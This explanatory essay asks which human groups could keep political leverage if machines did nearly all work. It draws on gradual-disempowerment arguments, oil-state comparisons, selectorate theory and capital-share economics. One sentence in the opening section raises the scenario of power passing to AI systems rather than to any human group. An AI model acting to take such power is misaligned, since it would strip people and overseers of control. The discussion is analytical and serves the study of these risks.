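# Human groups that might keep leverage under near-universal automation

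## What leverage is and why automation threatens it

Near-universal automation is a state in which machines can do almost all paid work, physical and mental, more cheaply than people. No economy has reached it, and perhaps none will. If one did, most people would lose their wages and probably one form of leverage, since employers and governments listen to people whose work they need. Leverage is the ability to make others suffer a loss, or go without a benefit, if they ignore your interests.

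A holdout group is a set of people who might still have leverage after most others have lost the leverage that came from their work. The candidates include owners of AI companies; pension savers; owners of land, energy and chip plants; workers in jobs where customers insist on a human or the law requires one; soldiers and police; and the staff of AI companies. The displaced majority is everyone outside the holdout groups whose labour is no longer needed.

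### Where leverage comes from

For most adults, the main source of leverage is their work. An employer who drives away a good worker loses whatever that worker would have produced. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the politics of automation, gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that do their engineers' laundry. The service brings in no revenue, but it helps keep engineers who could leave for a competitor.

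Owners of something scarce have leverage even if they don't work. A landlord or a shareholder can refuse to lease, sell or invest, so anyone who wants the asset has to negotiate with them. Soldiers and police have leverage because rulers need people to apply force for them. A crowd can get leverage through disruption, such as blocking a port, whether or not anyone wants its labour. Some leverage also comes from formal rights, such as the vote or the right to sue.

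Granted leverage rests on a law, contract or custom that others could withdraw. Formal rights are the clearest case, such as a rule that only a licensed human may sign a prescription, which gives doctors leverage. Granted leverage can last for generations, but once the people able to withdraw it would gain by doing so, its holders need some other source of leverage to defend it. Ownership is also partly granted, since a title deed protects an owner only as far as courts and police enforce it.

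Leverage is also different from income. A pensioner may live comfortably on a generous state pension and have only a vote to protect it. Companies that sell to the pensioner would have little reason to fight for the pension. Leicht (2025) explains why in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on whether people would flourish under full automation. If the government didn't levy the tax that pays for the transfer, other people would consume roughly the same amount instead. He thinks the same of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the world's computing power. The recipients would hold something valuable but could not stop anyone from taking it back.

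### The argument that automation removes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument, and Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion with more economic reasoning. The argument has about five steps, some more secure than others.

The argument that automation threatens leverage starts from the claim that states and companies now serve most people tolerably well, partly because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from implicit influence, which people have because nothing runs without them. They think implicit influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. States that needed soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Drago and Laine argue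 that powerful organisations look after people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect the organisations' hold on power.

The argument depends on how much of modern welfare these motives explain. Drago and Laine also credit affluence and the moral changes that followed the Enlightenment. Being needed for production can't fully explain welfare, because rich democracies spend heavily on retired people and get little work in return. They may do so because the retired vote, or because workers expect to be old one day.

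The next step in the argument is that AI removes this dependence nearly everywhere. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but a machine that can also do those other tasks leaves people with nowhere to move. Competition pushes companies to make the switch, since a company that keeps expensive humans loses ground to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues describe the effects on three parts of the state. Tax revenue would come from AI profits instead of wages. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would take over work that now requires people who can refuse an order. In the courts and ministries, software would draft and apply rules that officials now apply with some discretion.

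Drago and Laine therefore argue that organisations that get their revenue from AI lose their reason to invest in people, which they call the intelligence curse. They argue that this affects even the jobs commonly expected to survive because customers want a human. Parents may still want human teachers, they write, but would have no wages to pay them with, and the state would have no economic reason to fund the school. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind states that didn't.

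The fourth step, that formal rights do not survive for long by themselves, is the most open to doubt. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write the laws and even to explain them, and a government that could predict and contain protest would face few consequences for rolling back civil liberties. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but neither work has an example of an established rich democracy that stopped answering to its voters because it no longer needed their taxes. Much of the argument for this step therefore depends on the comparison with oil states discussed below.

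The last claim is that the losses reinforce each other and are hard to reverse. Redistribution is the natural remedy for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it moves the problem instead of solving it. People who live on state payments depend entirely on the state's goodwill, which gives the government economic leverage over them. This would happen when the government has less need of their goodwill and they have lost their own economic leverage over it.

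Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because automated industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They also consider that power could pass to AI systems rather than to any group of humans. Holdout groups would then keep their leverage only temporarily, if at all. Drago and Laine mostly assume that humans remain in charge at the top, at least for a while, and the question of which humans keep leverage makes most sense on that assumption.

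### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource, usually oil, and little from taxing its people. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of such countries to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor than countries with varied economies. Both works treat rentier states as the closest existing example of what a state funded by AI might look like. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold in rich countries when their government accounts start to look like those of oil states, with AI companies in the place of oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

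Oil states give mixed evidence. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. So a ruler who doesn't need the people's taxes may treat them well or very badly. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Omanis did have leverage, and it came from their capacity to disrupt.

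Norway avoided this outcome in a different way. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand avoided the damage. The comparison between AI and oil therefore seems limited, because many of the countries likely to adopt AI first already have elections and working courts, which most oil states lacked when the money arrived.

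Drago and Laine answer that few countries govern themselves as well as Norway, and that AI would be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop the population for later. An oil state also still needs people to staff its army and ministries. The second point is stronger. No oil state has ever been able to staff these without its own people, so we can't learn from oil states what would happen if one did.

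### How long institutions might outlast leverage

Leicht distinguishes three views on whether democracy, welfare and charity would survive if people lost their bargaining power. On the "thin veneer" view, these institutions depend on that power and would disappear with it. On the "deep utopia" view, people have a deep wish to look after one another, which scarcity has held back. Leicht himself holds the "thick veneer" view, that institutions would last for some time out of habit and inertia and then decay.

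Leicht argues that redistribution works today because most people hold jobs, face similar risks and can imagine being in one another's place. After full automation, a small, wealthy and influential class would share very little of that experience with everyone else, and might come to see welfare as a gift to strangers. Because the decay would be slow, there would be few warnings, and by the time the problem was obvious the majority would have nothing left to bargain with. Leicht concludes that even a moderate optimist should act as if the thick veneer view were true.

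Leicht takes the optimistic case from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and argues openly for automating all jobs. It holds that people would live on welfare and charity, and that goods would be very cheap. One argument for this is that societies have redistributed more and more over the past few centuries, even as armies became smaller and more technical, which ought to have weakened the threat from the masses. The other is that if AI makes everything cheaper, a tiny share of output would keep everyone at today's standard of living.

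Leicht accepts the trend but doubts that anyone knows what caused it, which matters a lot if the cause was leverage. He notes that a 1900 miner's standard of living would be cheap to provide today, but nobody sells it because products and expectations have changed. He adds that even small sums can be cut, citing American cuts to foreign aid. That example is weaker than it looks. If anything, it supports the value of formal rights, because the people who lost the aid had no vote in American elections, whereas a displaced majority would start with one. Drago and Laine give a simpler reply to the abundance argument, which is that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit, so abundance does not make it safe to be powerless.

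Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, are more hopeful about politics than about markets. They argue that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters find inherited wealth harder to defend than earnings. But capital moves abroad more easily than workers do, so they think taxing it would take international agreement. Whether democracy would last is the point in dispute, and on this they draw a distinction that the other works largely pass over. They write that real power may lie in being "necessary for production" or in being "sufficient for destruction", and that the second could remain widely spread when the first is gone. They compare this to how people had to start going to the gym once physical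 work no longer kept them fit.

This seems right as a general point about disruption, and Oman fits it. It is harder to turn it into an arrangement that anyone would want to live under. People would need enough capacity to disrupt to win a say, but not so much that they would wreck their society, and Trammell and Patel don't propose a way to achieve this. Governments would also have strong reasons to remove that capacity, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to let them do so.

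Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute the assumed speed. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Their argument concerns when people would lose leverage and leaves open whether they would. Slow adoption gives people more time, which is useful only if they use it to make the reforms.

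By late 2026 AI had improved greatly on benchmarks but had had little visible effect on employment. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures the share of 240 real freelance projects that an AI agent completes well enough for a paying client to accept. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (新智元, 2026, *AI打工大排行*) and 41.3% in November (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). Hinchcliffe warns against reading the score as a share of jobs. When the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*. US unemployment was 4.03% in November, its lowest since January 2025 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). In a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues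 (2026, *The AI expectations gap*), over half of the staff of the AI company Anthropic thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least 80% of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers. In the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is still well short of near-universal automation. In 2025 Drago and Laine saw a real chance that AI would outperform people at most valuable work within a few years. Leicht doubts that the technology is heading toward full automation at all, and Trammell and Patel decline to give a date for it.

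### What a holdout group's leverage is worth to others

If the argument is even partly right, much depends on which groups keep leverage, starting with their size. A few thousand people with strong leverage over governments could protect themselves and leave billions exposed. A government would find it hard to serve a group of several hundred million without also serving much of the public. Size also affects how many people a government must please to stay in power, which is the subject of a formal theory of ruling coalitions.

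Durability is how long a group's leverage would last as technology and law change. Those subject to the leverage tend to try to remove it, because they gain by finding a substitute for the group. A government that depends on its last human pilots has a good reason to buy aircraft that fly themselves. If the leverage was granted by law, changing the law may be enough to remove it.

A group's willingness to ally also matters, meaning whether it would use its leverage for anyone outside it. Leicht worries about a class that comes to regard everyone else as freeloaders, and such a class might not help them. In oil states, rulers have used resource money to keep the army and the social elite loyal, and those groups used their leverage for their own benefit.

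## How many supporters a government needs: selectorate theory

A ruler who spends oil money on the army and leaves everyone else poor may do so to stay in power, because the army could remove them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory, a general account of how this motive affects government, and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and work out which policies would keep them there.

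### The theory

Selectorate theory describes a political system mainly by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing a leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In a country that elects its president by popular vote, S is the adult citizens and W is about half of those who vote. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W its central committee. Electoral rules also affect the size of W. If two parties compete for each seat in parliament and a prime minister needs half the seats, the votes of about a quarter of the electorate can be enough.

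Leaders can reward supporters with public goods or private goods. Public goods, such as fair courts or national defence, benefit everyone, including people with no say in choosing the leader. Private goods, such as a monopoly licence or a bribe, go only to the people the leader picks. Leaders keep whatever they don't spend on either.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. If the leader spends it all on a public good, everyone in the society gets a benefit worth $20. If the winning coalition has 10 members, the leader can instead pay each of them $100, which they prefer. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10 and would rather have the public good. The two options are equal at 50 members. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth $20,000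 in total, but a leader who needs only 10 supporters still does better by handing out cash.

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives the general rule in a simplified model. The public good is worth one unit to each person and costs p units to provide. A leader who spends a total of D on private goods alone gives each of W supporters D/W. A leader who pays for the public good first and hands out the rest gives each supporter (D − p)/W + 1, which is larger whenever W is greater than p. In the example above, p is 50 because the public good costs 50 times what it is worth to one person. The rule doesn't depend on the number of people outside the coalition, so a hundred million outsiders give the leader no more reason to provide the public good than ten would.

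The ratio of W to S affects how loyal a leader's supporters are. Suppose a challenger tries to win over some of the leader's ten supporters. Once in office, the challenger will also need only ten people and may prefer others to the ones who helped. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition at W/S.

Suppose the $1,000 can go only on private rewards. If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has a one in two chance of receiving $100 from the challenger, which is worth $50 on average. The leader has to match that for each of the ten supporters, which costs $500 and leaves $500 for the leader. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the chance is one in a hundred and the challenger's offer is worth $1. The leader can then keep all ten supporters loyal for about $10 and keep the other $990. A leader therefore does best with a small coalition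 inside a large selectorate, which is roughly what a dictatorship with universal suffrage and rigged elections provides.

In the model, all members of the coalition count equally, want the same things and receive the same reward. This is a serious simplification for holdout groups, because the owner of a chip plant could probably do a government more damage than any single pension saver.

### The cross-country evidence

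In their book, the four political scientists compared countries with large and small coalitions on dozens of measures. They estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. They also estimated that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest cuts adult illiteracy by 20% to 40%.

Nobody can count a winning coalition directly, so selectorate theorists used a score with five possible values. A country gains points if, for example, its government isn't military, its chief executive didn't inherit the job or win it in a rigged election, and its parties compete. But standard democracy scores also use these criteria, and the coalition score is closely correlated with them. Democracies may treat people better because their leaders need many supporters, or because of something else about democracy, such as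 political culture.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in their paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how the book separated the effect of coalition size (W) from that of democracy. To measure the effect of W by itself, the analysis should have held each country's democracy score constant. Instead, it controlled only for the part of the score that W and S could not predict. It therefore counted everything that democracy and coalition size had in common as an effect of coalition size, just as if it had left democracy out.

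When Clarke and Stone restored the actual scores, 33 of the 70 results they checked failed. Of these, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. One of the reversals was government spending, as larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending. The original estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, which would leave a gain of at most a little over three years. Using a different measure of coalition size, they found two results in favour of the theory, ten against it and seventeen that were inconclusive.

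Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size now had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a finer measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. This measure generally did better than eight common indicators of regime type at accounting for 30 measures of what governments provide.

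These later tests are a substantive answer to Clarke and Stone, though they come from the people who invented the theory. It seems safe to say that governments that depend on many people tend to provide more for everyone. It is uncertain how much more they provide and whether coalition size is the reason.

The theory is also hard to apply to dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of that use, points out that autocracies often lack formal rules for replacing a leader, or have rules that don't matter, which makes it unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. An automated state that had stopped holding real elections would be equally hard to describe in these terms.

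### From "needed for work" to "needed for office"

Selectorate theory gives one way to state the argument that automation threatens most people's leverage. The first premise is that rulers need large numbers of people to produce revenue, run the administration and enforce the law, which is how Kulveit and colleagues describe taxpayers, the security forces and the legal system. The second is that machines will replace these people. The conclusion would be that the winning coalition (W) can shrink to a few holdout groups, such as the owners of the machines and whoever still commands the police, and that rulers would then pay off those groups and neglect everyone else.

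The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. W consists of the people who can keep a leader in office or remove them, and these may not be the people who do the state's work. In a dictatorship the two groups overlap a great deal. Commanding troops, for instance, makes a general both useful and dangerous to the ruler. In a democracy votes determine W, and a retired person's vote counts as much as a nurse's, so the government would need the same number of votes at the next election even if machines took over every job in the country.

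So automation shrinks W in a democracy only if elections stop determining who holds power. A government could cancel elections, falsify the count, or keep holding them but move the real decisions somewhere that elected politicians don't control. Automation could make each of these easier. Today, a leader who tries to ignore an election result needs officials to cooperate, police or soldiers to clear the streets, and a population that keeps working and paying taxes. If machines did these jobs, far fewer people could refuse.

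The closest thing to a test of this is Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's (2008) study of governments that receive money without needing much labour. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* adds the threat of revolution to the theory. In its model, public goods make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt. A leader who fears revolt can provide more public goods to reduce discontent, or restrict these freedoms to make organising harder. Restricting them harms the economy, but this matters less to a leader whose revenue comes from oil or foreign aid.

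They tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where coalitions were smallest and unrest was rising, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10% of national income was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these freedoms five years later. Where coalitions were largest, the extra money had no significant effect. In a second analysis of 134 countries, oil exports on that scale were also associated with a slight decrease in the size of coalitions that were already fairly small, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

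This is evidence against assuming that a government that stops needing people's work also stops needing their support to stay in office. Governments that already answered to many people could receive income that took little labour to produce without becoming more repressive, as Norway did with its oil. But the authors call their measure of unrest primitive, and they count general strikes both as a sign of unrest and, elsewhere, as a sign of freedom of assembly. Oil was also associated with fewer freedoms where unrest was falling, which they hadn't predicted. And like all evidence from oil states, the study can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed no human police or officials.

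A leader with a small coalition can keep most of the oil money, while one with a large coalition has to spend much of it on public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore think that such revenue gives leaders a strong incentive to shrink their coalitions. Revenue from AI would presumably create the same incentive.

Whether leaders can shrink their coalition depends partly on its members. In the model, members of a large coalition lose if it shrinks, because the leader cuts public goods. Members of a small one could gain, since fewer people would share the private rewards, but any of them might be removed. They therefore tend to resist, and a leader has to act by surprise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in July 1979. Within a week he called the country's leading officials to a meeting and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters,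 whom guards led away one by one. The remaining officials cheered, and Saddam later had 22 of the accused executed. A holdout group that helped a ruler dispense with the voters might be purged in a similar way.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison with oil to argue that legislatures should tax AI use before states lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper overstates the parallel. It lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, although Oman greatly reduced child mortality while it relied on oil revenue. But the advice about timing seems right, because voters can get such a law most easily while governments still depend on them for more than their votes.

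### What voters could still do in 2026

The vote is a form of granted leverage, but unlike most other forms, it belongs to nearly every adult, so a government that wants to abolish it has to act against a majority. It also doesn't depend on having a job, so it might be the main leverage a displaced majority has left.

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 showed that votes still had a considerable effect. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Democrats took both houses of Congress from President Trump's party. At least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House changed hands, and the Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The result gave them the power to investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending, but the president remained in office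 with two years left in his term.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped the Democrats in some important races. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent heavily in favour of faster AI development but struggled to turn the money into victories. Some ballots also included questions about AI, and *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) lists the results among the reasons the election matters for AI policy.

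Just before the vote, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to keep using the message. But it reasonably points out that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the count is good evidence that candidates expected the subject to win votes.

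It is weaker evidence that the subject did win them. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports a national survey of midterm voters in which about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) uses the same survey and attributes the result largely to voters' exhaustion with Trump. Data centres may have mattered through electricity bills, which some voters would count as part of the economy, but these findings do not suggest that AI decided the election.

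This matters less for the question of leverage than it might seem, because an election can bind a government whatever issues the voters care about, and this one did. A more serious limit is that unemployment was about 4% at the time. Most of these voters belonged to households whose work employers and the government still needed, so the election can't show whether a government would accept defeat by people whose work it no longer needed.

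### Whether the causes of democracy would survive automation

Historical explanations of democracy provide some indirect evidence about whether it would survive automation. If elites accepted elections because they needed workers, they may stop accepting them when they no longer need workers, but democracy might last longer if they had other reasons.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich extended the vote mainly out of fear. In their account, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise it, the poor threaten revolution. The rich could promise redistribution but break the promise once the danger had passed, so they extend the vote to make it credible. On this account, people's leverage comes from their ability to revolt, and their work matters only to the extent that it helps them do so. Automation would make strikes useless but would leave riots and blockades,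 at least until machines could suppress them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the account ignores the possibility of buying off some of the poor, which a government with large revenues from AI could more easily afford.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the literature and doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak reason, since most of the unrest that worried governments in the nineteenth century didn't depend on private gun ownership. The review itself notes that scholars have described democratisation in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as an attempt by elites to prevent unrest. It also quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

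The review puts more weight on three other causes: falling inequality, the need for mass armies and the growing value of educated workers. Automation would probably undo all three. The argument about armies belongs with the question of whether machines can replace soldiers. Von Knebel admits a gap in the argument about education. Schooling took decades to produce returns and its benefits spread across the whole economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to support wider political rights to get it. If employers' need for skilled workers was only a small part of why democracy arose, losing that need would do less harm.

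Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that the losers of an election accept the result when doing so would hurt them less than overthrowing the system. The rich are more likely to accept a loss when incomes are fairly equal, because the majority then demands less redistribution, and when the country is wealthy enough that higher taxes hardly hurt them. They are also more likely to accept it if they can move their assets abroad, since that limits how much any government can take.

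Boix expects full automation to raise average incomes in advanced economies and make assets more mobile, both of which favour democracy. He also expects it to make the gap between owners and everyone else extremely wide, which works against democracy. If owners tolerate elections because they can move their capital out of reach, the government that voters choose can't tax the main source of income, so the vote would be a poor substitute for wages even if every election were fair.

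Boix is nonetheless fairly optimistic about rich democracies. Between 1800 and 2007, democracies became dictatorships 69 times. About half of these cases happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none in a country above $10,000. But every country in this record still depended on human labour, so we can't tell from it whether rich democracies were protected by their wealth or by the large, educated workforce that produced it.

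The other reason for optimism is what Boix calls re-equilibration. If a technology harms many voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to respond, for example with retraining, new transfers or limits on the technology. This works only if the shock isn't too sudden and politicians still answer to the public. Boix worries about the second condition because of money in politics. The richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10% to 15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. The poor results of the pro-AI groups in 2026 suggest that political spending doesn't always succeed, at least when voters dislike what the donors want.

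Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is the most pessimistic of these writers, though he presents his scenario as a tail risk. In it, elites who no longer depended on the masses would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He mentions the samurai, skilled swordsmen who lost their place in Japanese society once peasant conscripts with rifles could defeat them.

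The samurai example shows that a group can lose its standing quickly when others no longer need its skill. But the samurai had no votes, and the change that ruined them made the state depend on more people. Carvalho's argument also mostly concerns what elites would want, and in a working democracy elites would have to win or bypass elections before they could repeal public education or refuse a basic income.

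## Owners of AI companies

If machines did nearly all the work, their owners would seem the most likely to keep leverage. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, said at Davos that AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

The claim that owners would keep leverage has three premises: income moves from wages to capital (the machines, buildings, software and other assets that firms use in production), the state keeps enforcing property rights, and owning shares brings control over companies as well as dividends. Control matters because someone who only collects dividends has little to withhold.

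### Whether income would move to capital

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers as wages. In rich countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%. Whether it rises or falls as machines accumulate depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating machines raises the capital share when the elasticity is above 1, in which case machines and labour are called gross substitutes, and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1.

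Suppose the capital share is one third, so owners receive 50 cents for every dollar of wages. Capital then grows tenfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to wages is multiplied by 10^((σ − 1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If σ is 0.5, the multiplier is one tenth, so owners get 5 cents per dollar of wages and the capital share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, the multiplier is about 3.16, so owners get $1.58 per dollar of wages and the capital share rises to about 61%.

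| Elasticity | Capital share after tenfold growth | Total capital income | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | falls by 80% | × 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | × 5.4 | × 1.7 |

Wages rise in every row, even where the capital share nearly doubles. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that automating more work raises wages while reducing labour's share, as long as that share is above a level that depends on the amount of capital per worker. So owners can gain importance without workers becoming powerless. Workers lose most of their leverage only when a machine can do the same job cheaply.

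In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he held that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. They reason that tools such as hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them. A review of 2,419 published estimates supports this view, finding that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. But robots that can also do the workers' jobs stay useful however many there are, so Trammell and Patel expect owners' share of income to rise towards 100% once labour is no longer a bottleneck.

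Recent statistics don't settle whether automation has started shifting income to owners of capital. The capital share in American business outside farming has reached 44% on one measure, but the share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that much of the measured rise came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs. Neither has much to do with machines replacing people. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) include a higher capital share in a set of long-term scenarios for the American economy, and call the size and timing of AI's effects highly uncertain.

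Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, show that owners might not take everything even if machines eventually did almost every task. In their model, machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The tasks complement one another, so when machines make some things plentiful, the things that still need people become more valuable. The capital share approaches 100% only if

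θ > (1 − σ)(A − δ − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, A is the output per unit of capital in a fully automated economy, δ is the rate at which owners' capital wears out, and ρ is the return people need to put off spending. The condition describes a race between automation and saving. Faster saving helps workers because more machines raise the value of the tasks people still do.

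Bond and Kremens estimate the rate of automation, θ, at about 0.9% a year, using American data from 1970 to 2019 and an elasticity of about 0.5. They conclude that automation is too slow for capital to take over, which their other figures imply would require a θ above roughly 2.4%. Their estimate is useful for the past but a poor guide to the next few decades, since the data end before modern AI. The recent jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that θ could rise a lot, although employment statistics do not show an increase yet.

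The model shows that, even under near-universal automation, workers might earn a large part of national income if machines did 99% of tasks and nobody could do without the 1% that people still did.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also accepts that the capital share could rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would reach 100%. It could do so only if people had no comparative advantage at anything or if capital grew without limit. Unlimited growth requires the next machine to be worth building however many already exist, and Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes this harder. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want another 3%, the return on new machines must stay above 33% a year indefinitely.

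The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Old chips lose value mainly because a dollar buys more computing power each year, so total computing power can keep growing while each chip becomes worthless. Owners also don't need 100% of income to have leverage, since at 70% governments would already depend on them for most of the tax base.

### Who holds the shares

Income that goes to capital need not go to AI companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of what railways added to the economy went to people who could now move goods cheaply, and only a small part went to railway companies. If AI developers compete hard on price, much of the gain may likewise go to their customers, or to owners of whatever else becomes scarce.

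Whichever companies profit, a small minority of people owns most of the shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, people hold different mixes. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

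According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of these assets in the first quarter of 2026. The next 40% held 11.6%, down from a peak of 21.2% in 2002, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. In the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion, about half of the total, and the richest 0.1%, roughly 130,000 households, held $13.3 trillion, nearly a quarter.

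These figures cover both privately held and listed corporations but leave out shares in workplace pension plans. They are also partly projections, because the underlying household survey takes place only every three years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

Ownership of AI companies is probably more concentrated still. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that income from AI will vary more between people than income from other capital, which already varies more than wages. One reason is that many AI companies grow large before the public can buy their shares. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing value of ideas and software, which small investors find hard to assess.

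Ordinary workers can still get some protection by buying technology shares. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reasoned that these shares would most likely gain from a huge AI disruption and could make up for part of a worker's lost income. But the protection is proportional to how much people can invest beforehand, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

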